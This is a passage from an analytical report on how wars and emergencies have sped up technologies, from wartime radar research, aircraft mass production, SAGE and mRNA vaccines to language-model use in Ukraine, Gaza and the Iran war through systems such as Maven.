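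Clusters with twice the wartime share had 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. The growth wasn't steady. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their pre-war level by 1948, and passed ten times that level by 1965.

Gross and Sampat find that the wartime contracts had a lasting effect because they brought the right people together in particular places. The later rise came as companies moved in, new ones started, and inventors learned from others nearby. Gross and Sampat rule out patents that built directly on the wartime inventions as the source of the rise, along with the firms and inventors who had worked on those inventions. Later federal money helped but was not essential.

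The estimates compare clusters with each other, so they don't measure the national gain. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two places widens although the country has gained nobody. Gross and Sampat therefore also compare American with foreign patents. In the quarter of technologies with the most wartime funding, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970. This is better evidence of a national change, but the Cold War also brought large military orders for electronics, one of the main fields that the office had funded. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of those orders from that of the wartime funding. Patents are also weak evidence of how soon troops used the results.

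### Aircraft on the assembly line

Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, after the fall of France. Two leading economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone, the US aircraft industry built about twice that number.

Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand, to each customer's specification. Car makers had used mass production for decades, but aircraft managers insisted that it couldn't work for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts. They were right about the cost at pre-war volumes, because orders for a few dozen planes didn't justify retooling a factory. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that once wartime orders arrived, the government agreed to buy standard models and then make each service's alterations in separate centres. Most contracts repaid a firm's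 audited costs and added a fixed fee per aircraft, which made retooling much less risky. The car industry supplied advice and managers.

Output per worker rose as production rose, and economists have long cited this as proof that people learn by doing. But the government also sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so good performance may have attracted the orders. Ilzetzki shows that this problem affects the traditional calculations. When commanders wanted more bombers for strategic reasons, demand rose on all bomber production lines, regardless of how efficient any one line was. He therefore predicts demand on each line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. His monthly records cover 61 plants and 83 models, and include the hours of work that went into the last aircraft delivered each month.

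A 1 per cent rise in demand raised total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by about a third of 1 per cent. Plants that used their machinery most intensively early in the war gained about twice as much as the others over the following year. A manager with idle machines can meet a new order by adding a shift, but one whose machines already run day and night has to find a better method. The busiest plants subcontracted more work and did more to limit absenteeism. There is also suggestive evidence from newspapers and company reports that they were more likely to switch to assembly lines when demand was high.

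This finding casts doubt on the common belief that wartime America succeeded because the Depression had left it with spare capacity. Ilzetzki's comparison of busy and slack plants was not randomized, and the busy ones were older on average, though adjusting for age doesn't weaken the result. Even his slack plants were busy by peacetime standards, so the finding may not hold for an economy with a lot of idle machinery.

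Germany's experience suggests that prewar preparation mattered more than the wartime emergency. Scherner and Streb examined the audit reports of six firms and found that, in aircraft, the important changes came before the war. The government introduced fixed-price contracts in 1937 and told producers in 1938 to concentrate on a few types. Output then grew continuously through learning and extra capacity. Historians usually credit Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942, with a sudden leap in production. American output soared under contracts that repaid producers' costs, while Germany moved away from such contracts, so the form of contract was probably less important than large orders for a few standard models.

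### From a Soviet bomb to commercial computers

The federal government paid for most early digital computers in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). During the Second World War, the Army funded ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer, but it was ready only after the fighting had stopped. Its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The Korean War then led IBM to enter the computer market, according to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). IBM originally named its first machine the Defense Calculator but dedicated it in April 1953 as the 701.

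The largest project of the period was an air-defence network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of its origins shows how quickly a frightened government can start a project. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when American intelligence had thought it was about three years away from having one. George Valley, a physicist at MIT, visited a radar station and found leftover wartime equipment and barely trained operators. Soviet bombers could fly in beneath the radar beams. The solution was a dense chain of radars feeding one computer, which would have to track aircraft as they moved.

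No such computer was on the market, and the manufacturers Valley telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. But another group at MIT was already building one, called Whirlwind. It had begun as part of a flight simulator for the Navy, which was about to abandon it. In September 1950, about a year after the Soviet test, engineers sent radar signals down a telephone line to Whirlwind and watched an aircraft appear on its screen. The Air Force's chief scientist then proposed a laboratory with about 100 staff and $2 million a year. By the mid-1950s, the laboratory had about 1,800 staff and more than $20 million a year.

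Contractors finished the last of the 22 command centres in 1963. The network had cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and each centre used over 49,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 250 tons, according to The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). The demonstration had taken one year and the full system fourteen. The Air Force needed some of the extra thirteen years to build a continental network around the computer. By the time it was finished, the main threat had shifted to missiles, which made the network's value questionable, as the Computer History Museum notes.

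Commercial computing benefited more clearly. Noble's *IBM Research Center* reports that Air Force contracts brought in over half of IBM's data-processing revenue in the 1950s, and that 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees were working on SAGE at the peak. IBM learned to make magnetic core memory for SAGE and used that knowledge in its commercial machines. IBM also describes SAGE as a platform for products including the programming language Fortran and the System/360 family of the 1960s, but this is the company's account of its own history, and the link is looser than for core memory.

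SAGE arrived late as a defence against Soviet bombers and was never tested in an attack. But there is a good case that the Soviet bomb helped bring computers into wide use sooner, because it saved a computer that was about to lose its funding and gave IBM years of paid experience with computers.

### Chips for missiles and the Moon

Semiconductors followed a similar course, though private companies did more of the early inventing. Scientists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor in December 1947 while looking for better parts for communication systems. The Army Signal Corps immediately saw its military use. Ruttan reports that by 1953 the Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development and had underwritten a large factory in Pennsylvania. It later subsidised plants for several other companies.

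In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made a crude integrated circuit, which put several components on one piece of semiconductor. Fairchild Semiconductor independently found a way to make such circuits without wiring them by hand. Early integrated circuits cost too much for most commercial buyers. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and during the missile and space race that followed, the US government became a customer that cared more about weight and reliability than price. The Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of an improved Minuteman missile, and MIT engineers chose them for the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft. These orders gave manufacturers practice at large-scale production, and their costs fell.

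By Ruttan's figures, defence buyers took almost 80 per cent of all American semiconductors in 1960. Most of these were still single transistors, so the figure is better evidence of the industry's dependence on the military than of the military's role in integrated circuits. The armed services also insisted on "second sourcing", meaning that at least two companies had to be able to make each part. This protected supply and spread manufacturing knowledge to new firms.

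The government did not know in advance which design would succeed. The Signal Corps also paid the electronics company RCA to develop the micro-module, a stack of tiny standard components that integrated circuits soon made obsolete. Military orders were not needed at every step. Intel developed its first microprocessor, the next major advance, for a Japanese calculator company.

### Ruttan's case and Field's

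Ruttan counts six general-purpose technologies to which American military research and purchasing contributed heavily: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He argues that private firms can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and that they can't capture enough of a new technology's benefits when those benefits spread widely. A defence ministry can wait that long, and it will buy early versions that nobody else wants.

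Ruttan has a good example in aircraft. In the late 1940s, Boeing doubted that sales of a commercial jet would repay its development cost. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem, and the 707 airliner followed. The internet is probably his best case. It grew from a network that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began in the late 1960s and demonstrated in October 1972. Engineers and officials took another quarter of a century to solve the technical and institutional problems of opening it to everyone. Ruttan thinks no organisation other than ARPA would have supplied the money and expertise.

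Ruttan's list is open to several objections. Ding and Dafoe leave out aircraft because aircraft propulsion has a limited range of uses, and they point out that some general-purpose technologies developed without military money. Ruttan himself says that the early development of electric power took place entirely in the private sector. Nuclear power is weak support for his case, since its expansion in the United States had stopped by the end of the 1970s. By then, American utilities had settled on reactors related to one that the Navy chose in 1950 to power a submarine. *Review article*, a review of his book in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal*, found the research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn". A larger weakness is that he starts with technologies that became important and looks back for military money, which was behind a great many technologies in the Cold War United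 States, including some that failed.

Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, looks at the whole of manufacturing and reaches a bleaker view of the Second World War. He calculates total factor productivity with a standard formula:

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{output growth} - 0.7\times\text{labour growth} - 0.3\times\text{capital growth}$$

The rates in the table come from *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) and *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023).

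| Period | Change in manufacturing productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | +3.05% |
| 1941–1944 | −3.7% |
| 1941–1945 | −5.1% |
| 1941–1948 | −1.4% |

Field puts most weight on the last row because it starts and ends in more or less peacetime years. Barely 5 per cent of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941. The wartime rows are less reliable because around 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no market price in the usual sense.

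He blames the decline mainly on sudden changes in what factories made. Firms that had been good at making cars had to learn to make something else. They ran short of materials, hoarded what they could get and stopped when a part was missing. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes, he accepts that learning raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but by less than it had fallen the year before. Most of the gains were specific to one product, and the country soon stopped making most of those products.

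The result depends partly on how one counts government-owned factories. In Field's data they add 8 per cent to manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 per cent in 1948, though some of their equipment was of little use after the war. Leaving these factories out entirely would reduce the yearly decline in productivity from 1.4 to about 0.5 per cent, compared with growth of 3 per cent a year in the 1930s. Field's claim that the war was a "detour" relies on a guess that productivity would have kept growing at its 1930s rate without the war.

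Field's and Ilzetzki's findings seem to conflict but can both be right, because Ilzetzki follows each aircraft model on its own production line, while Field adds up everything, including the cost of changing from one product to another. Field explains the difference using heavy bombers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a B-24 takes 40,000 hours to build at first and 10,000 at the end. The factory then changes to the larger B-29, which starts at 90,000 hours and comes down to 30,000. The hours per bomber fall during both runs. But if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the factory is only as productive at the end of the second run as it was at the end of the first, and if it is worth two, productivity has dropped by a third. Nobody knows how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, because no bomber was ever sold on an open market.

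Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that mobilisation laid the foundations for post-war growth. Field wrote against that view, and Gordon remains sceptical of Field's reading. But evidence from other conflicts gives Field some support. An official study in 1946 concluded that American manufacturing workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914. The economists Ramey and Shapiro found that the build-ups for Korea and Vietnam and under President Reagan also lowered manufacturing productivity in their first years.

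Field and Ruttan mostly address different questions. Field measures seven years of manufacturing, so his figures don't rule out a radar laboratory helping to start an industry that matured in the 1960s. Most of Ruttan's examples come from several decades of Cold War spending, so they are evidence about rivalry rather than war. Gross and Sampat's evidence suggests that the research effort had lasting effects, but Field makes a strong case that much of the skill in mass-producing particular weapons did not. Armed forces that learn one AI product in a hurry could lose much of that skill when they replace it, unless the people and working methods carry over.

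### Drones and armoured trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan

In the wars after 2001, by contrast, the most urgent purchases were of equipment with few uses. Roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, where their ordinary vehicles had flat undersides that took the full force of a blast. In the 1970s, engineers in southern Africa had developed a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects the explosion. Marines in Iraq formally asked for vehicles with this kind of hull in 2005, but little happened until 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Thousands then reached Iraq within about a year.

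Although the technology was ready, the danger was plain and the users had asked for safer trucks, the Pentagon lost two years before somebody senior enough took up the cause. This resembles Posen's account of civilians forcing change on a reluctant service. Once the money came, adoption was quick because it required little else. Crews needed training and mechanics needed parts, but no headquarters had to reorganise. The effects were narrow for the same reason. When the wars wound down, the services scrapped or gave away many of the vehicles, which were too heavy for much of the work they expected to do next.

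The Predator drone had flown over Bosnia in 1995, and the Air Force had test-fired a missile from one before the attacks of September 2001. The wars that followed rapidly increased the number of drones and the hours they flew. The drones produced far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 partly to deal with the surplus. Buying more aircraft had moved the bottleneck from collecting video to analyzing it. This pattern is common with general-purpose technologies, and it is likely to appear sooner when an emergency leads a force to expand one part of a larger system quickly.

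### Vaccines within a year

Covid-19 shows that a non-military emergency can also speed up a technology. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that December regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines made with messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein.

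Researchers had done much of the work before the pandemic. Some had worked for decades on getting messenger RNA into cells without provoking a harmful reaction. Others had studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein a vaccine should target and how to hold it in the right shape. The technology was nearly ready, much as Whirlwind had been in 1949, but no regulator had yet approved a messenger RNA vaccine for general use.

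A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of trials before it pays for the next, and builds a production line only when it expects approval. In 2020 governments promised to buy Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the United States paid some companies to develop and manufacture them at the same time. Trial stages overlapped, and companies made doses that they would have had to throw away if the results had been bad. This cost more money but saved months, and it didn't require anyone to skip the large final trials. Those trials also ran quickly because so many people were catching the disease that differences between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated soon showed.

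Other vaccine candidates failed in the same emergency. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021. The German company CureVac also used messenger RNA, but its first vaccine was less than 50% effective, and the company withdrew it. Governments succeeded partly because they had backed several candidates and did not need all of them to work.

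### Crash programmes that failed or came late

Four conditions recur in the successes: a nearly ready technology, a buyer who promises to pay, spare industrial capacity and quick feedback from users. This is only weak evidence that the conditions caused the successes, because failed projects may have met them too. The wartime research office's projects are useful for testing this because they include failures. Gross and Sampat name synthetic penicillin among those that failed despite early enthusiasm.

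Penicillin comes from a mould, and in the early 1940s supplies were tiny. The office backed work on making the drug from simpler chemicals and on growing the mould in quantity. The chemists trying to make it from simpler chemicals had money, talent and an obvious customer, but they did not find a practical method during the war. The chemist John Sheehan achieved a full synthesis only in 1957. Growing the mould in large tanks worked before the war ended. Both projects served the same medical need and the same buyer in the same emergency, so their results differed because one method was closer to working than the other.

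Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber by April 1942, and the United States had almost no source of its own. Field writes in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that many people had foreseen the danger and that there were three known remedies: stockpiling rubber, growing a rubber-bearing shrub called guayule, or making synthetic rubber. Factories eventually produced synthetic rubber in bulk, but too late to prevent a shortage that hurt both productivity and military capability. No scientific breakthrough was needed, but the government had not committed itself on the necessary scale while there was still time to build the plants.

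| Programme | State of the technology when the alarm came | A committed buyer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production of aircraft | Proven in cars, untried in aircraft | Yes, from 1940 | Output far above the target by 1944 |
| SAGE | Suitable computer under construction | Yes, from 1950 | Complete in 1963, when missiles were the main threat |
| Integrated circuits | Working but expensive | Yes, from the early 1960s | Used in missiles and spacecraft, then almost everywhere |
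| Blast-resistant vehicles | Proven since the 1970s | Only from 2007 | Thousands in Iraq within about a year |
| Messenger RNA vaccines | Decades of research, no approved vaccine | Yes, during 2020 | First authorisations in December 2020 |
| Synthetic penicillin | No workable method | Yes | No practical method before the war ended |
| Synthetic rubber | Chemistry known, few plants | Not on the necessary scale before 1942 | Too late to prevent the shortage |

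A committed buyer is not enough, because a failed effort had one too. A ready technology is not enough either, as the rubber shortage and the two lost years in Iraq show. The two together come closer to explaining the pattern. Spare capacity looks the least necessary of the four. The aircraft plants that improved most had little of it, and the vaccine makers needed new production lines. But both could draw on people with related skills, who are harder to produce quickly than factories. Skilled people can also run out. By the autumn of 1941, Bush's organisation had already drawn 78 per cent of America's top physicists into its work, according to a count that Gross and Sampat cite.

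User feedback probably affects how well a tool works more than how soon it arrives. The armoured vehicles and the vaccines were tested in real use within months, but SAGE was never used against a Soviet bomber, so its builders could only guess how it would have performed. Rosen's point that war leaves an organisation short of time and information also applies, since feedback is useful only if somebody has time to act on it.

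Seven programmes are too few to establish a rule, especially when they are well known because of how they turned out. A fair test would take every programme that some government declared urgent and count how many delivered in time.

General-purpose AI would meet two of the conditions more easily than most of these technologies did. Commercial customers already pay for working models, so the technology does not need a military buyer to survive, whereas Whirlwind needed the Air Force. The precedents are less encouraging about what happens after the purchase. Safer trucks spread fast because they changed so little, but the computers in SAGE needed radars, telephone lines, buildings and trained operators across a continent before they could do the job they were bought for.

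## What happened to military AI use in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran?

Military use of AI rose in all three wars, but the kind of AI differed. Ukraine's forces have mainly adopted AI made for one task, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. In Gaza, the Israeli military added commercial language models to targeting systems it had built itself. In the Iran war, American military staff used language models inside the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017. Gaza and Iran are therefore better evidence about general-purpose AI. In both cases, the military had signed contracts with its main suppliers well before the fighting began.

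### Ukraine: fast corrections to single-task AI

When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had many programmers, cheap commercial drones and a digital battlefield map called Delta, which volunteers had begun building after Russia's first attack in 2014. The government did not approve Delta for all the armed forces until February 2023, when many units were already using it.

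The US military usually starts acquiring a new tool by writing a requirement. In Ukraine, a drone crew that loses its video signal to Russian jamming can message the manufacturer the same day. An engineer changes the radio or software and sends back a few modified drones, which the crew flies in combat before returning the recordings. If the change works, other units ask for it. Units can often pay from their own budgets or from donations, so the manufacturer can make its first sale without waiting for the ministry. The government has mostly built on this practice. In April 2023 it launched Brave1, an organisation that gives developers grants and introduces them to units willing to test their products. In 2025 it opened an online market where units can spend points earned for hits confirmed on video.

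Short feedback loops save time because a new design needs many corrections, and each one has to wait for the results of the last. For example, if a guidance program needed eight rounds of correction before crews could rely on it, it would be ready in 16 weeks at two weeks a round. If each round took six months because it required a formal report, a contract change and a test range booking, the same engineers would need four years. Shorter rounds also make each attempt less risky, since a bad idea wastes two weeks instead of six months.

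Ukraine needs some of this speed just to keep up, because Russian units adapt too. A frequency change that defeats their jammers one month may fail the next. Short feedback loops also depend on errors that people can see. A pilot sees on camera when a drone misses a lorry, but a language model's summary that omits an important sentence may mislead a staff for months before anyone notices. Combat should therefore improve drone guidance faster than it improves AI for analysis and planning.

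People train software to detect targets in drone video by labelling vehicles and guns in thousands of frames. The software then draws boxes around similar shapes in new footage, and a person checks each box before anyone acts on it. Ukraine's defence ministry has a system of this kind, called Avengers. The war supplies far more footage to learn from than any exercise could, but old footage becomes less useful as crews hide their vehicles under nets and weld cages onto them.

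On the drone itself, AI mostly helps with the last stretch of the flight. The pilot chooses a target, flies towards it and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the drone pointed at the target even if jamming cuts the link.

Autonomy had not gone much further by mid-2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held that year, one speaker knew of no true AI-enabled swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their own actions) anywhere in the world. In Ukraine, one operator might control five drones at once, possibly ten. Drones had carried very little AI until a couple of years earlier, though both armies were now adding it quickly. Ukraine has had acute danger, willing buyers and constant feedback for more than four years. If it still has no swarms, the most likely reason is that the technology was not ready, as with synthetic penicillin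 in the 1940s.

There is much less public evidence about the use of language models in Ukraine. Analysts have used software to transcribe and translate intercepted Russian radio since 2022, and language models can search and summarise the reports that reach headquarters. But there seem to be no public usage figures like those for Gaza and Iran, so we cannot tell from Ukraine how much an invasion speeds up the adoption of general-purpose AI. The war is better evidence of how quickly an army can improve a cheap, narrow tool. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars also serve as testing grounds from which other states learn.

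### Gaza: commercial models and borrowed servers

Israel already had AI targeting software when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations panel discussed two systems known from press reports: Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which recommends people to target. Both are single-task AI. The military also had access to commercial suppliers. In 2021 Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and AI services, and its armed forces had worked with Microsoft for decades.

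The best figures on what changed come from an Associated Press investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), based on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. It reports three increases, which cover different services and periods.

| What the journalists measured | Change from just before the attack | Reached by |
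|---|---|---|
| Use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence | Nearly 200 times the earlier level | March 2024 |
| Data stored on Microsoft's servers | Doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes | July 2024 |
| Use of Microsoft's banks of servers | Up by almost two-thirds | First two months of the war |

The first row has attracted the most attention, but it is the hardest to interpret. The journalists published the ratio without the amounts behind it, and they could not tell which OpenAI models the military had used. A ratio of 200 usually means that the starting level was very low. The baseline was also roughly the week before the attack, during the Jewish festival of Sukkot, when many Israelis are on holiday. The other two rows show that the military, already a large customer, needed more of what it was buying. Together, the three rows suggest that the military had been using Microsoft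 heavily for storage and computing but hardly at all for AI.

Other changes in those months may also have contributed to the increase. OpenAI's models had been on sale through Microsoft's Azure cloud for less than a year when the attack came, so many organisations that were not at war were also starting from almost no use. In January 2024, two months before the peak that the journalists found, OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its terms and began to allow some national security work. The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of the war, the new products and the looser terms.

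Even so, the war probably mattered a great deal. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the Israeli military's top information technology officer, said in a 2024 presentation that wartime demand had strained the military's own servers and made it rely more on outside vendors. Server use also jumped within the first two months of the war, before OpenAI changed its terms. An army that runs out of computing capacity during a war cannot build a data centre in time, but it can rent more capacity from a company it already has a contract with.

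Israeli intelligence staff used Azure to transcribe, translate and search phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. An officer told journalists that he used it to search large amounts of text for conversations between two people, or for people giving each other directions. Staff could then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. General-purpose tools were therefore used before target selection, to make intercepted speech searchable. The Israeli military said that its analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that AI helps them find targets faster without reducing accuracy.

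OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies forbid customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. This is compatible with the findings, because the military bought the models through Microsoft. Microsoft at first declined to comment, but about three months later it acknowledged in an unsigned blog post that it had supplied AI for the war. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, according to The Boston Globe's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. A supplier may have little way of finding such evidence, since it does not normally see what happens after an analyst reads a translated phone call. In September 2025, after newspapers reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft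 cut off some of the storage and AI services the unit had been using.

### Maven before Iran

The United States had been preparing its main AI tool for much longer. Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the image-recognition models, and its Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the software licences and managed the functions that handle text.

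*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the Maven Smart System handles a target. The system takes in data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports; in 2024, the regional command responsible for the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The software then lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time needed. The user can order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

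Very little of that requires a language model. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that it was fair to ask how much of the system is AI and how much is ordinary software for combining data. The system gained language models in late 2024, after Palantir partnered with Anthropic to put Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Users can ask the models questions about documents, have them look for patterns in thousands of image detections, or build small automated assistants without writing code.

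In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who did the job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison probably overstates Maven's benefit, because an exercise is easier than a war. Any gain must have come from image recognition and better data handling rather than general-purpose AI, because Claude had not yet been added to the system. An anonymous official, quoted in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS draws on, estimated that language models increase targeting speed another fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition, but no public test supports the estimate.

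### Thirty-eight days of bombing

The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count of 8 April reported by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That count covers all targets struck in the campaign, and no official has said how many of them AI found.

American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran over 38 days. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon later gave a figure of 2,000 for the first four days. If these counts are comparable, the rate fell to about 330 a day for the next three days and stayed about the same for the remaining 34. The opening strikes probably relied heavily on deliberate targeting, in which staffs choose and examine targets ahead of time. Planners had years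 to prepare such lists for Iran. AI should save the most time in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during the fighting, but the published totals do not separate the two. The totals also depend on how many aircraft and bombs were available, which no software could increase.

Usage figures are more direct evidence of how the war affected adoption. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports the main figures, which came from a Pentagon spokesperson. From one month to the next, use of Maven rose by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. The number of tokens used on the busiest day rose by 4,425 per cent, and at one point daily use reached about 20 billion tokens.

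A rise of 4,425 per cent means that the new level was 45.25 times the old one. If the 20 billion refers to the same peak, the busiest day of the earlier month had used about 442 million:

$$\frac{20\ \text{billion}}{1 + 44.25} \approx 442\ \text{million tokens}$$

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that Maven's use on the top-secret network was nearly 2 billion tokens a day, which he equated to about 1.5 billion words or up to 6 million pages (C4ISRNET, 2026). The other rows of the table use the same conversion.

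| | Tokens in a day | Words | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest day of the earlier month (implied) | 442 million | 330 million | 1.3 million |
| Top-secret network, as of June 2026 | Nearly 2 billion | 1.5 billion | Up to 6 million |
| Peak during the war | About 20 billion | 15 billion | 60 million |

The figure of 60 million pages measures how much text models processed, not how much people read, and it can count the same page many times. A model that answers ten questions about a 100-page report may process the whole report ten times, which counts as 1,000 pages. Automation can raise the count much faster. An assistant that checks 1,000 intelligence reports of 2,000 tokens each for changes every ten minutes would process 288 million tokens a day. Seventy such assistants would process more than 20 billion tokens a day, even if they found nothing new.

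The Pentagon's own figures suggest that something like this happened. Tokens on the busiest day rose to 45 times their earlier level, while use of the classified system did not quite double. Unless the Pentagon defines "usage" very oddly, most of the growth came from more text per user or session rather than from more people. According to Breaking Defense, which wrongly describes tokens as mathematical operations, a heavy civilian user might use up to 250,000 tokens a day. At that rate, it would take 80,000 people to use 20 billion tokens in a day, about as many as CSIS estimated had Maven accounts. Software developers who leave AI agents running can use far more than 250,000 a day, so a smaller group could have reached 20 billion, but only by automating work.

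Token use can rise because an analyst has managed to search every report on a missile site, because a badly designed assistant keeps rereading the same files, or because staff have switched to a model that writes out longer reasoning before it answers. Measuring military value would require comparing outcomes, such as the time from detecting a launcher to striking it or the share of targets that staff identified correctly, with and without the language models. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the activity had produced in Iran.

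### Did Claude or Grok do the work?

The language models in Maven came from private companies, and there are two competing sets of claims about which one the military used against Iran. The first is that staffs used Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon, lists as undisputed that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They had also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. On 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing began, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop two limits on their use. They gave the Pentagon six months to phase the products out, so Claude was still available when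 the war started.

That makes the press reports plausible but does not confirm what Claude did. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites only "reporting" for Claude's role in the strikes, and lists many tasks in the targeting process that AI could support, from combining intelligence to assessing damage after a strike. CSIS says more definitely that Claude had powered Maven's language tools up to the time of writing. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026), the government acknowledged in March that operations linked to the war were still using Claude.

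Stanley made the second claim in a sworn statement in June. He said Maven had enabled American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", a government version of the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He also said Grok was deployed in Maven for work including targeting, intelligence and recruitment.

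Stanley made the sworn statement to help xAI in court, so it carries less weight against anonymous reports than a responsible official's sworn statement normally would. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, had sued over 27 gas turbines that powered xAI's data centres in the Mississippi area, alleging that the company had installed them without the necessary permits. The Justice Department wanted the judge to dismiss the suit, and Stanley's statement supported its argument that shutting off the turbines would harm national security. The government therefore had a reason to make Grok sound as important as possible. Its own memo also weakened the case that Grok was irreplaceable because, according to Gizmodo, it described Grok as one of three models able to support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks.

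The statement is also unclear about Grok's role. It credits Maven with the 2,000 strikes and Grok with greater efficiency, but C4ISRNET notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat, and the news site Spill notes that he did not say when it was deployed. On 3 March, as the first 96 hours were ending, Fortune (2026) reported only that xAI had reached a deal for Grok's use in classified systems. In later remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, because fitting them into classified systems takes a lot of work.

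This evidence suggests that Claude was much more likely than Grok to be the language model used in the first four days, and that Grok played a larger part later. Grok may already have been running in some part of Maven by 28 February, but Michael's account makes it hard to believe that it had a major role. Neither claim establishes that a language model chose targets. Both companies' models could have been summarising documents while older image-recognition programs and human staff found the targets.

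### What the war added

Use of Maven was growing fast before the bombing of Iran. According to CSIS, Palantir claimed that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years, and it reportedly exceeded 20,000 by May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol attributed the increase to the war. The table compares these figures with what the earlier trend would have produced.

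| Date | Users if doubling every six months from 20,000 | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | 127,000 | Over 100,000 |

September's user count was no higher than expected from the pre-war trend, and may have been somewhat lower. This weakens the claim that the war doubled the number of users, but does not prove that the war had no effect. Fast growth tends to slow once the keenest people have signed up, and the war may have prevented that slowdown. It may also have brought a rush of new accounts in March, followed by slower growth. The trend comes from the company that sells the software, though the January figure fits it closely.

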